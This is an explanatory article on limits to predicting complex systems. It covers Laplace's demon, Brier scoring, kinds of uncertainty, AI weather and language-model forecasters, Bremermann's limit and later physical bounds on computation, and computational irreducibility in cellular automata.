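# Fundamental limits on predicting complex systems, for computers and AI forecasters

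## What predicting a complex system involves

Predicting a complex system means saying in advance what something like the weather, an economy, an ecosystem or an electorate will do. Astronomers publish the times of eclipses decades ahead, but no forecaster can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year. According to several arguments, no computer or intelligence, however powerful, could fully close this gap. Some of these arguments come from physics, which may limit how fast matter can process information, and others come from mathematical logic and the study of chaos. A more recent worry is that AI systems that learn to forecast from human writing may also learn human errors. These arguments would rule out very different things if they are right, and assessing them requires some vocabulary.

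### Systems, states and models

The system is the part of the world the forecaster wants to know about. Its state at a given moment is everything about it that affects what it does next. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) describes this in the notation of dynamical systems theory. The state space X is the set of all states the system could be in. The time evolution φₜ maps the initial condition x₀ to the state φₜ(x₀) at a later time t. A model is the forecaster's version of X and φₜ, and either can be wrong.

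To predict a planet's orbit around the Sun, the state needed is only three numbers for position and three for velocity for each body whose pull matters, and the law is gravitation. The *Essay on probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an example of what such predictions can achieve. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and narrowed the date of its closest approach to the Sun to about the beginning of April 1759, and the comet returned that year.

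The weather is harder to predict. Physicists know the laws of moving air well, but the state consists of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at every point of the atmosphere, and instruments sample only some of those points. An election is harder still, because there is no agreed list of what belongs in the state of an electorate (opinions, but also turnout, money and recent news) and there are no equations for calculating how that state will change by polling day.

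Weather and elections are complex systems, but an orbit is mostly not. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon declined to define the term formally, but roughly described a complex system as a large number of parts that interact "in a nonsimple way". *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (2012) still reported no agreement on a precise definition. It instead listed reasons for calling a system complex, such as having many different interacting parts, as cities, companies, the climate and political parties do. For prediction, the useful definition is close to one from the New England Complex Systems Institute, quoted in *Systems Theoretic Techniques for Modeling, Control, and Decision Support* (2010): a system of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to derive from the individual parts.

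A system's behavior can be hard to derive but still predictable in some respects. Anyone can forecast that July in London will be warmer than January. *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (2021) therefore argues that predictability is a property of a particular variable over a particular period. In the same atmosphere, large-scale pressure patterns have a typical limit of about two weeks, while rainfall rates may have a much shorter one. A variable's forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average.

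### Laplace's thought experiment

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can analyze all of this. He wrote that to this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Frigg and colleagues divide its ability into three parts. The demon knows the exact initial condition, knows the true law by which the system changes, and can compute the result for any state and any future time as fast as it likes.

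Each proposed limit on prediction either denies the demon one of these powers or makes a real forecaster less accurate for having less of it. Bremermann's limit, a conjectured maximum rate at which a gram of matter can process information, rules out unlimited computing power, and some questions can't be settled by any algorithm. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so small errors in observation can become large errors in the forecast. A model that has learned errors from its training data has the wrong laws. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, adds that quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know about the state, and argues that a demon subject to physics would be considerably weaker than the one Laplace described.

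Salganik (2024), in *Killing Laplace's Demon*, a reading note for a university course, argues against using the demon because real forecasters are so far from having all three of its powers that asking what it could do is useless, and because the image teaches the wrong intuition about predictability. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) argues instead that readers mistake the demon for Laplace's conclusion. Laplace's text supports this. Shortly after introducing the demon, he remarks that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, that only our ignorance makes the two seem different, and that probability is relative partly to this ignorance and partly to our knowledge. Salganik's objection is fair against anyone who treats the demon as a target to approach, but it has less force against using the demon as a checklist to ask which power is missing in any claimed limit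 and whether a better machine could supply it.

### Point forecasts and probability forecasts

A point forecast names one outcome, such as 14 degrees at noon or a win for the incumbent. A probability forecast says how likely an outcome is, such as a 70% chance of rain. The demon needs only point forecasts. To study forecasters who know less, Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but has slightly imprecise measurements. The Freshman also has imprecise measurements, and the law it uses is slightly wrong.

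The Freshman and the Senior Apprentice both forecast the fish population of a pond, week by week, as a share r of the most the pond could hold. The Freshman's rule puts next week's share at 4r(1 − r). The Senior Apprentice uses the true rule, which contains a small extra term, and the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Frigg and colleagues drew a true starting value, picked 1,024 starting points consistent with it to represent measurement error, and ran them all forward on a computer under each rule. Under the true rule, the points scattered too widely for a point forecast to be useful, but their distribution still gave the Senior Apprentice sensible odds on where the real population was. The Freshman's distribution overlapped with hers fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks the two distributions barely overlapped, and his assigned very low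 probability to what actually happened.

A forecaster with imperfect measurements can give probabilities instead of point forecasts, but this may also fail if the law behind the forecast is imperfect. Frigg and colleagues conclude that model error limits prediction more than chaos does. They support this with a general mathematical argument as well as the pond example, but the example can also be read more mildly, since the flawed model did tolerably well for four steps. How soon a small error in the law ruins the forecast will depend on the system and on how far ahead one looks.

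### Scoring a probability forecast

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, that does not show that her forecast was wrong. Judging her probabilities requires many forecasts and a score that summarizes them. The most common score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe.

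In its modern form, the Brier score is the average of (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8²) if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the Brier score squares the error, a forecaster expects the best score, which is the lowest, when she states the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is p and states q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. If she believes the probability is 80%, she expects a score of 0.16 if she states 80% and 0.20 if she states 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event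 Forecasting* (2026) lists the Brier score among several.

Published Brier scores follow different conventions, so comparing them requires checking which one was used. Brier summed the squared errors over every possible outcome, so "rain" and "no rain" both counted and the worst score was 2. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a recent test environment for AI forecasters, also scores all the outcomes on offer, so a forecast that spreads probability evenly over K outcomes scores 1 − 1/K. For a yes-or-no question that is 0.5, whereas the same forecast scores 0.25 under the convention that counts only one of the two outcomes.

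A low score can also reflect easy questions. In Brier's example, three of ten days are wet. The forecasts he tabulated scored 0.19 on his scale, while a person with no skill who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42. The gap between the two scores measures skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies the same check to language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, comparing them with a forecast that ignores each question's content and always gives the base rate, the share of such questions that end in yes. The check matters most when one answer is rare. If 5% of questions end in yes, a person with no skill who always says 5% scores under 0.05, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

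A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that the stated probabilities were related to the observed frequencies, but matched them poorly enough that he advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A person who says 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Brier noted that the useful forecasts are mostly those near 0 and 1, provided that the outcomes match them.

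### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The term p(1 − p) in the expected score is a floor that depends on what the forecaster knows. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster whose only information is that exact frequency averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose she buys a barometer and finds that rain follows on 55% of the days when the pressure is falling and 5% of the others, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. Her floor drops to about 0.15, even though the weather hasn't changed.

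Machine learning researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be removed with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a Swahili word and a coin toss. Someone who knows no Swahili may think *kichwa* is equally likely to mean "head" or "tail", just as they would with the two sides of a coin. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but no source of information "except Laplace's demon" could tell them how the coin will land.

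Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups of cases may overlap when a learner sees one measured feature of each case but separate cleanly when it sees two, so uncertainty that looked like chance disappears. However, a model with more features needs more data to fit, so uncertainty about the right model increases. *JUCAL* (2026) also acknowledges that, in practice, measuring something else can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) argues that even in a deterministic universe, nobody can measure the state of every object. Every forecaster therefore works with a coarse-grained description, one that omits detail, and some uncertainty comes from the choice of description.

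More data may not reduce a forecaster's uncertainty if it is the wrong kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden fair coin has landed heads or tails. In region 0, where all the training data come from, each label is the result of a fresh toss, independent of the hidden coin. In region 1, every label is the result of the hidden coin. A learner predicting a label in region 1 faces one bit of uncertainty. A billion more examples from region 0 would not reduce it, but one example from region 1 would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the ways the forecaster can gather data. Elections are a rough parallel. Decades of results under one voting system may reveal little about a quirk that appears only under another, while a single election under the new system could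 expose it.

Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor given some specified information. A claim that uncertainty is irreducible is therefore incomplete without a description of the information the predictor has.

### Three kinds of impossibility claim

"Nobody can predict this" may mean that no predictor can do it with any amount of resources, that no predictor can do it with a given set of measurements, amount of energy or number of years, or only that a given method can't do it. A proof is the natural support for a claim about every predictor. A claim about limited resources needs an estimate of what the task requires, and it no longer applies when the resources grow. A record of failures supports only a claim about the methods that failed, over the period in which people tried them.

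*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* makes a similar distinction. Actual predictors know too little about the past and make mistakes in calculation, but these limitations are contingent, and the philosophically interesting limits are those that would remain without them.

Weather models that learned from about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). The meteorologist Edward Lorenz and others had long doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well by learning from past data, and one estimate cited in the paper put the requirement at about 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate cannot have covered every way of learning from data, though it is easy to read as if it did. Sceptics of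 language models have had to revise their views faster. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster revisits his claim from a year earlier that the best of these models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He says the claim was probably true then, but he thinks the models are now close.

### Two kinds of AI forecaster

The weather models in that comparison are learned simulators, models trained on measurements of a physical system to step its state forward in time. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe them, a neural network takes in the three-dimensional state of the global atmosphere and outputs the state some 6 to 24 hours later. That output is then fed back in to produce the next step, and the process repeats for as many days as the user wants. Training adjusts the network until its steps match the record of past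 weather, without anyone writing the laws of physics into the basic step. The record is a reanalysis, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model, and it leaves out small-scale detail and some variables. Unlike the demon, a learned simulator therefore starts from an imprecise state and an approximate law inferred from examples.

The other kind of AI forecaster is a language model, which is trained to continue human-written text and usually trained further on human ratings or checked results. It assigns probabilities to events described in ordinary words, such as a candidate winning an election, which researchers call judgmental forecasting. Some developers train models specifically for this. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) turns daily news into large numbers of practice questions with known answers. Other developers use a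 general-purpose model with a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system, from the company FutureSearch, which was asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing among other things the 200 or so viruses that cause colds and the difficulty of getting people to use a daily spray against a mild illness.

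AI forecasters have become good quickly. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Telling the Future*, written before that tournament closed, cautions that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head trials.

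Learned simulators depend on a long, regular series of measurements, such as readings taken every six hours for forty years, and no such record exists for an electorate. To predict elections, wars and legislation, a language model has to rely mostly on what people have written, including polls, statistics and mistaken theories about why voters behave as they do.

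## Bremermann's limit on information processing

Laplace's demon can calculate any future state as fast as it likes, but real computers are made of matter, and physics may limit how fast matter can process information. Bremermann (1962) proposed the best-known limit of this kind in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*. He conjectured that no data processing system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the conjecture is right, the limit applies to every possible forecaster, including brains, laptops and machines not yet imagined.

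Bremermann used "processing" to mean transmission. He counted the total number of bits that pass each second through all the channels within a digital computer, such as those between the memory and the arithmetic unit. The mass in his limit is that of a self-contained machine, including its power supply. Some people he told about the bound wanted sharper estimates for particular machines. He agreed that those would be useful, but thought his bound mattered because it did not depend on how the computer was built.

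### The derivation

A machine can act on information only if something physical represents it. Bremermann called such a thing a marker, a term he borrowed from the mathematician John von Neumann. Examples include a hole in a paper tape and the magnetization of a spot on a magnetic strip. A marker with n possible states can represent at most log₂ n bits, so two states give one bit and eight states give three.

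Suppose each marker stores information as its energy level. The machine has a total energy E, and it can distinguish two levels only if they differ by at least ΔE. If it put all the energy into one marker with n = E/ΔE levels above zero, that marker would hold log₂(n + 1) bits. It can store much more by using n markers that each hold either no energy or ΔE, which together hold n bits. If n is 1,000, the single marker holds about 10 bits and the n markers hold 1,000.

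Two results from physics then limit n. By Einstein's equation, a mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light, so E cannot exceed mc². For ΔE, Bremermann used the energy-time uncertainty relation from quantum mechanics, ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant. He took it to mean that a measurement lasting Δt cannot determine an energy more finely than h/Δt. In that time the machine can therefore read at most mc² ÷ (h/Δt) = mc²Δt/h bits, or mc²/h bits per second.

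In the units Bremermann used, c² is 8.99 × 10²⁰ and h is 6.63 × 10⁻²⁷, so c²/h is 1.36 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. His figure is higher because he rounded c² up to 10²¹, which gives about 1.5 × 10⁴⁷, and then rounded that up to 2 × 10⁴⁷. The result is still a valid upper bound. He considered the estimate generous in any case, since a machine must use some of its mass as measuring apparatus and some of its capacity for redundancy to guard against errors.

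He then imagined a computer the size of the Earth that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed. He put the planet's mass at just under 6 × 10²⁷ grams and its age at up to 10¹⁰ years, with about 3.1 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. Multiplying these out gives

(2 × 10⁴⁷) × (6 × 10²⁷) × (3.1 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 4 × 10⁹² bits,

which he rounded up to 10⁹³. By an estimate he cited, chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, so even this computer could not go through them all. Problems that need more than 10⁹³ bits of processing later became known as transcomputational.

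Bremermann called the result a conjecture because, as he wrote, the argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem".

### Objections to the derivation

The most serious objection concerns the uncertainty relation. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) explains that physicists soon proved the relation between position and momentum rigorously, but had much more difficulty with the one between energy and time. The same proof does not work there because quantum mechanics does not generally treat time as a measurable property of a system, as it does position. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm reinterpreted the energy-time relation by showing that a system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to change into a state fully distinguishable from its initial one. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm later pointed out that the relation limits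 how fast the system itself changes, but not how quickly someone can measure its energy.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calls the older reading a fallacy that Aharonov and Bohm "put to rest". Bremermann's derivation depends on that reading, so it fails as a proof. Lloyd also reports complaints that Bremermann neglected cases where several quantum states have the same energy and ignored nonlinear effects in communication.

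Other physicists have reached similar limits with better arguments than Bremermann's, and Bekenstein and Schiffer review this work in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*. Bremermann later tried a different derivation, adding a quantum noise term to Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Critics objected that he had used a classical formula to get a quantum result and that his treatment of noise was obscure. Bekenstein and Schiffer nevertheless considered him "vindicated to some extent", because sounder arguments also lead to a maximum number of bits per second proportional to energy.

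One of Bekenstein and Schiffer's proofs concerns a signal that must itself indicate when it arrives, so silence cannot count as a message. Such a signal, with average energy E, can carry at most about 1.43 E/h bits per second. If E is the whole energy of one gram, the limit is 1.94 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, which by coincidence is just under Bremermann's rounded-up figure. This only partly vindicates Bremermann. When the receiver knows in advance when to expect the signal, the bound fails for very faint signals, and Bekenstein and Schiffer have to restate it using the maximum energy available instead of the average. Their results also apply to communication, not computation, which they left out of the review because they thought its relation to communication at the elementary level was not well enough understood.

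Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, makes the separate objection that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. A signal needs at least L/c to cross a processor of length L. A smaller processor shortens this time, but a processor with too much mass for its size collapses into a black hole. Gorelik combines these constraints and finds that no operation can take less than about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, whatever the processor's mass. A serial machine, which performs one operation after another, could then process at most 10⁴³ bits per second, well below Bremermann's figure for a single gram.

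This objection works against applying the limit to serial machines, but Bremermann was counting the bits in all channels together, and many slow channels can add up to a high total. He also knew that serial machines face a tighter limit. He had sent his conjecture to W. W. Bledsoe in 1960, and Bledsoe used it to show that a computer built from ordinary materials, with a density below 20 grams per cubic centimetre, needs at least about 10⁻²⁰ seconds to retrieve anything from memory.

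### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, set aside the question of measurement and ask how many distinct states a physical system can pass through in a given time. Two quantum states are distinct, or orthogonal, if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. Mandelstam and Tamm's limit depends on the spread of a system's energy, which can be arbitrarily large even when the average is small, so it does not cap the speed of a computer with a limited energy supply. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) to reach a distinct state.

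The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, whose weights p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. Each component rotates like a clock hand at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is the complex number

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ), where ħ = h/2π,

and the two states are distinct when S(t) = 0. The real part of S is Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ). For every x ≥ 0, it is true that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = Eₙt/ħ into this inequality for each component and taking the weighted sum gives

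Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Therefore t ≥ h/4E.

Some systems reach this limit exactly. An equal combination of a state with energy 0 and a state with energy 2E swings back and forth between two distinct states, and each swing takes h/4E. Margolus and Levitin found that passing through a long sequence of new states is slower, taking at least about h/2E per step, so each extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second.

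Lloyd applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that all of its mass was available as energy, which gives 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules. If each operation takes at least h/4E, the laptop can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. Dividing the work among many parts does not raise the total, because N logic gates sharing the energy equally would each run at 1/N of the speed. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology beyond Earth, lists Bremermann's bound and the Margolus-Levitin theorem among the fundamental constraints on any computer.

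Per gram, Lloyd's limit is 5.4 × 10⁴⁷ operations per second and Bremermann's is 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Lloyd's limit applies to changes of state, while Bremermann's applies to the communication of bits. These rates can differ because a machine that flips one bit on and off changes state without sending information anywhere, and a single change of state can alter a thousand bits. Margolus and Levitin stress that earlier bounds based on average energy, including Bremermann's, apply to communication and not to the rate at which a system moves through distinct states.

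### Why energy alone does not limit computing speed

Lloyd's calculation assumes that each operation takes the computer to a new distinct state. That seems natural, since flipping a bit from 0 to 1 does exactly this. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer can avoid it. (His abstract gives the minimum time in the Margolus-Levitin theorem as h/2E, but the original theorem has h/4E, and h/2E is the figure for long sequences.)

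Jordan started from a design by the physicist Richard Feynman in which some of the machine's quantum bits, or qubits, act as a clock that counts the operations completed. The clock can hold many readings at once, and Jordan set it to a broad wave spread over about as many readings as the computation has operations. The computation advances as the wave moves through the possible readings. After each small movement, the wave still overlaps almost completely with its previous position. Over the whole computation, it passes through only about three distinct states, whether there are a thousand operations or a billion.

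A wave this broad could start with part of the computation already done, or end with part of it unfinished. Jordan prevents this by adding idle steps before and after the real ones. In his worked example, a circuit of G operations has 2G idle steps on each side, and a measurement at the end gives the completed answer at least 88% of the time. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order.

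In this design, the ratio of computing speed to energy grows in proportion to the number of operations, with no upper limit. The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds, but it does not imply a maximum number of operations per second.

Jordan thinks it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, but restoring a limit requires more assumptions. Making his machine arbitrarily fast at a fixed energy also requires arbitrarily strong interactions between qubits, so a cap on their strength might be enough. He leaves that question open, along with whether the design could work despite noise and imperfect parts. Another possible assumption is a limit on how closely qubits can be packed and how fast signals can travel between them. If neighbouring qubits are a tenth of a nanometre apart, roughly the width of an atom, even light takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between them.

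*Physical limits on information processing* adds general relativity, which limits how much energy a region can hold before it becomes a black hole, and derives a maximum processing rate from that limit. It still uses the Margolus-Levitin theorem to count operations, so Jordan's objection applies to it as well. Bremermann's number is best treated as a plausible estimate of how fast a gram of matter could compute, because its original proof is invalid and no modern replacement works for every kind of computer.

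### Limits on heat and storage

Landauer's bound is the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases information. Von Neumann suggested in 1949 that every logical operation has such a minimum, but Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that destroy information do. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives the minimum as kT ln 2 for each erased bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The basic laws of motion are reversible, so the information in an erased bit cannot disappear. If no part of the computer keeps a record of it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times as much. Charles Bennett showed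 in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible operations, so in principle a computer can avoid releasing most of this heat. However, it will still make errors, and Reilly and Lloyd point out that correcting them means either erasing the record of what went wrong, which releases heat, or storing an ever-growing list of past errors.

Under the Bekenstein bound, a system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits. Jacob Bekenstein first inferred the bound from the physics of black holes. Without some such limit, throwing ordinary matter into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For one kilogram inside a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. By comparison, NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory for its Rubin AI chip, or about 2.3 ×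 10¹² bits. The bound rules out one of the demon's powers, since nothing of finite size and energy could store a starting state to infinitely many decimal places. It also leads to another speed limit. An object of radius R needs a time of at least R/c to pass a given point. Bekenstein and Schiffer divide the stored information by this time, which cancels R and leaves a maximum rate proportional to energy. Their argument covers only information that travels inside a moving object.

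### Today's computers and the limit

AI forecasters run on chips whose speed and weight are public. NVIDIA rates its H200 NVL, a plug-in card for AI, at up to 3.34 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Puget Systems, a computer seller, lists its weight as 1.28 kilograms. That gives

3.34 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.28 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram.

Each of these operations is arithmetic on many bits. Counting a generous 1,000 bits for each gives 2.6 × 10¹⁸ bits per second. Bremermann's limit for a kilogram is 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, about 8 × 10³¹ times the card's figure. Lloyd's limit is about 2 × 10³² times the card's figure. The real gap is wider, because the mass in Bremermann's limit includes the power supply, which the card's weight leaves out.

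Newer chips narrow the gap only slightly. NVIDIA's figure for the H200 relies on a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, while its figure for the Rubin chip, 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at the same precision, does not. Without the shortcut, Rubin is about ten times faster than the H200, which reduces a gap of nearly 32 orders of magnitude by about one. Lloyd says ordinary computers are so far from the limit because nearly all of their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computing, and because they use billions of electrons to represent a single bit.

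The training of AI models is also tiny on this scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, gives the largest known training run as that of Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 1,000 bits per operation, that is 5 × 10²⁹ bits. One gram of matter working at Bremermann's limit would finish in

5 × 10²⁹ ÷ (2 × 10⁴⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

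Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), so a larger run may exist. Even a run a million times larger would take that gram only a few trillionths of a second.

Bremermann's limit therefore does not restrict any forecaster today, and it cannot explain why current forecasts of the weather, the economy or elections go wrong. Computers are much closer to the physical limit on heat. The transistor in Reilly and Lloyd's estimate gives off 35,000 times the minimum heat set by Landauer's bound, while its speed is below Bremermann's limit by a factor of about 10³².

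The limit matters more for exhaustive search, which solves a problem by checking every possibility. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. A factor of 8 × 10³¹ is about 106 doublings, so replacing the H200 card with a machine of the same weight running at Bremermann's limit would let an exhaustive search handle only about 106 more variables in the same time. Bremermann cared about the limit for this reason. He concluded that speed alone would not solve the difficulties computers then had with recognising patterns and proving theorems.

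That conclusion doesn't rule out better methods, and the second half of his paper is about one. If an organism has 10,000 genes with two versions each, there are about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many for all of them to have occurred in nature. Evolution has produced well-adapted organisms anyway, by building on variants that already worked. A forecaster can do something similar only if its problem has a shortcut.

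## Problems with no computational shortcut

Bremermann's figure of 10⁹³ bits, the most an Earth-sized computer could process in the age of the Earth, supports a simple argument that some systems are too big to predict:

1. A complex system has more than 10⁹³ possible states.
2. Predicting the system requires examining all of them.
3. No computer could examine that many, so no computer can predict a complex system.

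The first premise is easy to satisfy. A system of n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, which exceeds 10⁹³ once n reaches 309. Bremermann wrote that no machine could check all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ combinations of 300 such variables. That number is just below the limit, unless each check takes about 500 bits. Chess far exceeds the limit. So does his example of a mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white cells, which is much coarser than a television picture but has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.

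The second premise is usually false. Suppose 309 people vote in an election with two candidates. They can fill in their ballots in more than 10⁹³ ways, but the winner's total is at most 309, and a pollster can estimate it by asking some of the voters. *Prediction* (2010) mentions the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. A forecaster can predict the room's temperature without knowing those paths.

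Even a forecaster who wants every detail only needs to follow the states the system passes through. If 309 switches each react to their neighbours, a computer can simulate a million steps with 309 million updates, and almost none of the 10⁹³ possible states ever occur. If she is unsure of the starting state, she can run the simulation from a sample of likely ones, as in the fish pond example.

The argument has more force when the task is to find the best of all possible combinations. Even then, Lipton and Regan, in *Transcomputational Problems*, list several ways around the limit, such as finding a better algorithm, accepting an answer close to the best one, or exploiting special structure in the cases that matter. Testing whether a 200-digit number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root would take about 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, but better algorithms take a fraction of a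 second. Lipton and Regan also describe the first program written by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, which was meant to find a route for a knight that visits every square of a chessboard. Before running it, he realised that trying every move would take about 10²⁵ years.

Chess programs look for good moves rather than provably best ones. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and programs on ordinary laptops now beat every human player. They search a limited number of moves ahead, discard most lines of play and estimate how good the remaining positions are. This method does not settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, which is still unknown, but it makes the result of a game between a laptop and a grandmaster easy to predict.

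Researchers have proved a minimum circuit size for some problems. Lipton and Regan cite a proof by Larry Stockmeyer about a class of logical formulas short enough to fit in eight lines of text. Any circuit that could decide all of them would need more logic gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. They point out that a small program might still correctly decide every formula that anyone could actually produce.

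### Computational irreducibility

A small system can also be hard to predict if the only way to learn its future state is to compute every step in between. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) credits the idea to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied it in cellular automata.

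A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update simultaneously at each step, according to one rule. In the simplest kind, called elementary, the cells form a single row and each is black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

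Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Let aₙ be 1 if cell n is black and 0 if it is white, and let ⊕ give 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Then

aₙ(t + 1) = aₙ₋₁(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₁(t).

Applying the rule twice gives

aₙ(t + 2) = aₙ₋₂(t) ⊕ aₙ(t) ⊕ aₙ(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₂(t) = aₙ₋₂(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₂(t),

because anything combined with itself cancels out. Two steps of rule 90 are therefore the same as one step in which each cell looks at the cells two places away. By the same reasoning, four steps are one step with cells four places away, and so on through the powers of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps replace a million steps. The colour of one cell after a million steps depends on just 128 cells in the starting row, while working it out step by step would take about 10¹² updates.

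Rule 30 differs only slightly from rule 90. A cell's next colour is aₙ₋₁ ⊕ (aₙ or aₙ₊₁), where the bracket is 1 if either cell in it is black. The "or" prevents the terms from cancelling. Rule 30 produces patterns that look random, and nobody has found a shortcut for it comparable to rule 90's. That doesn't prove none exists, and *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the same doubt about irreducibility in general.

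Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that for repetitive patterns and nested ones, such as those of rule 90, the effort of finding the state after t steps typically grows with the number of digits in t. For an irreducible system, the effort grows with t itself, so each extra decimal digit in t multiplies the work by ten.

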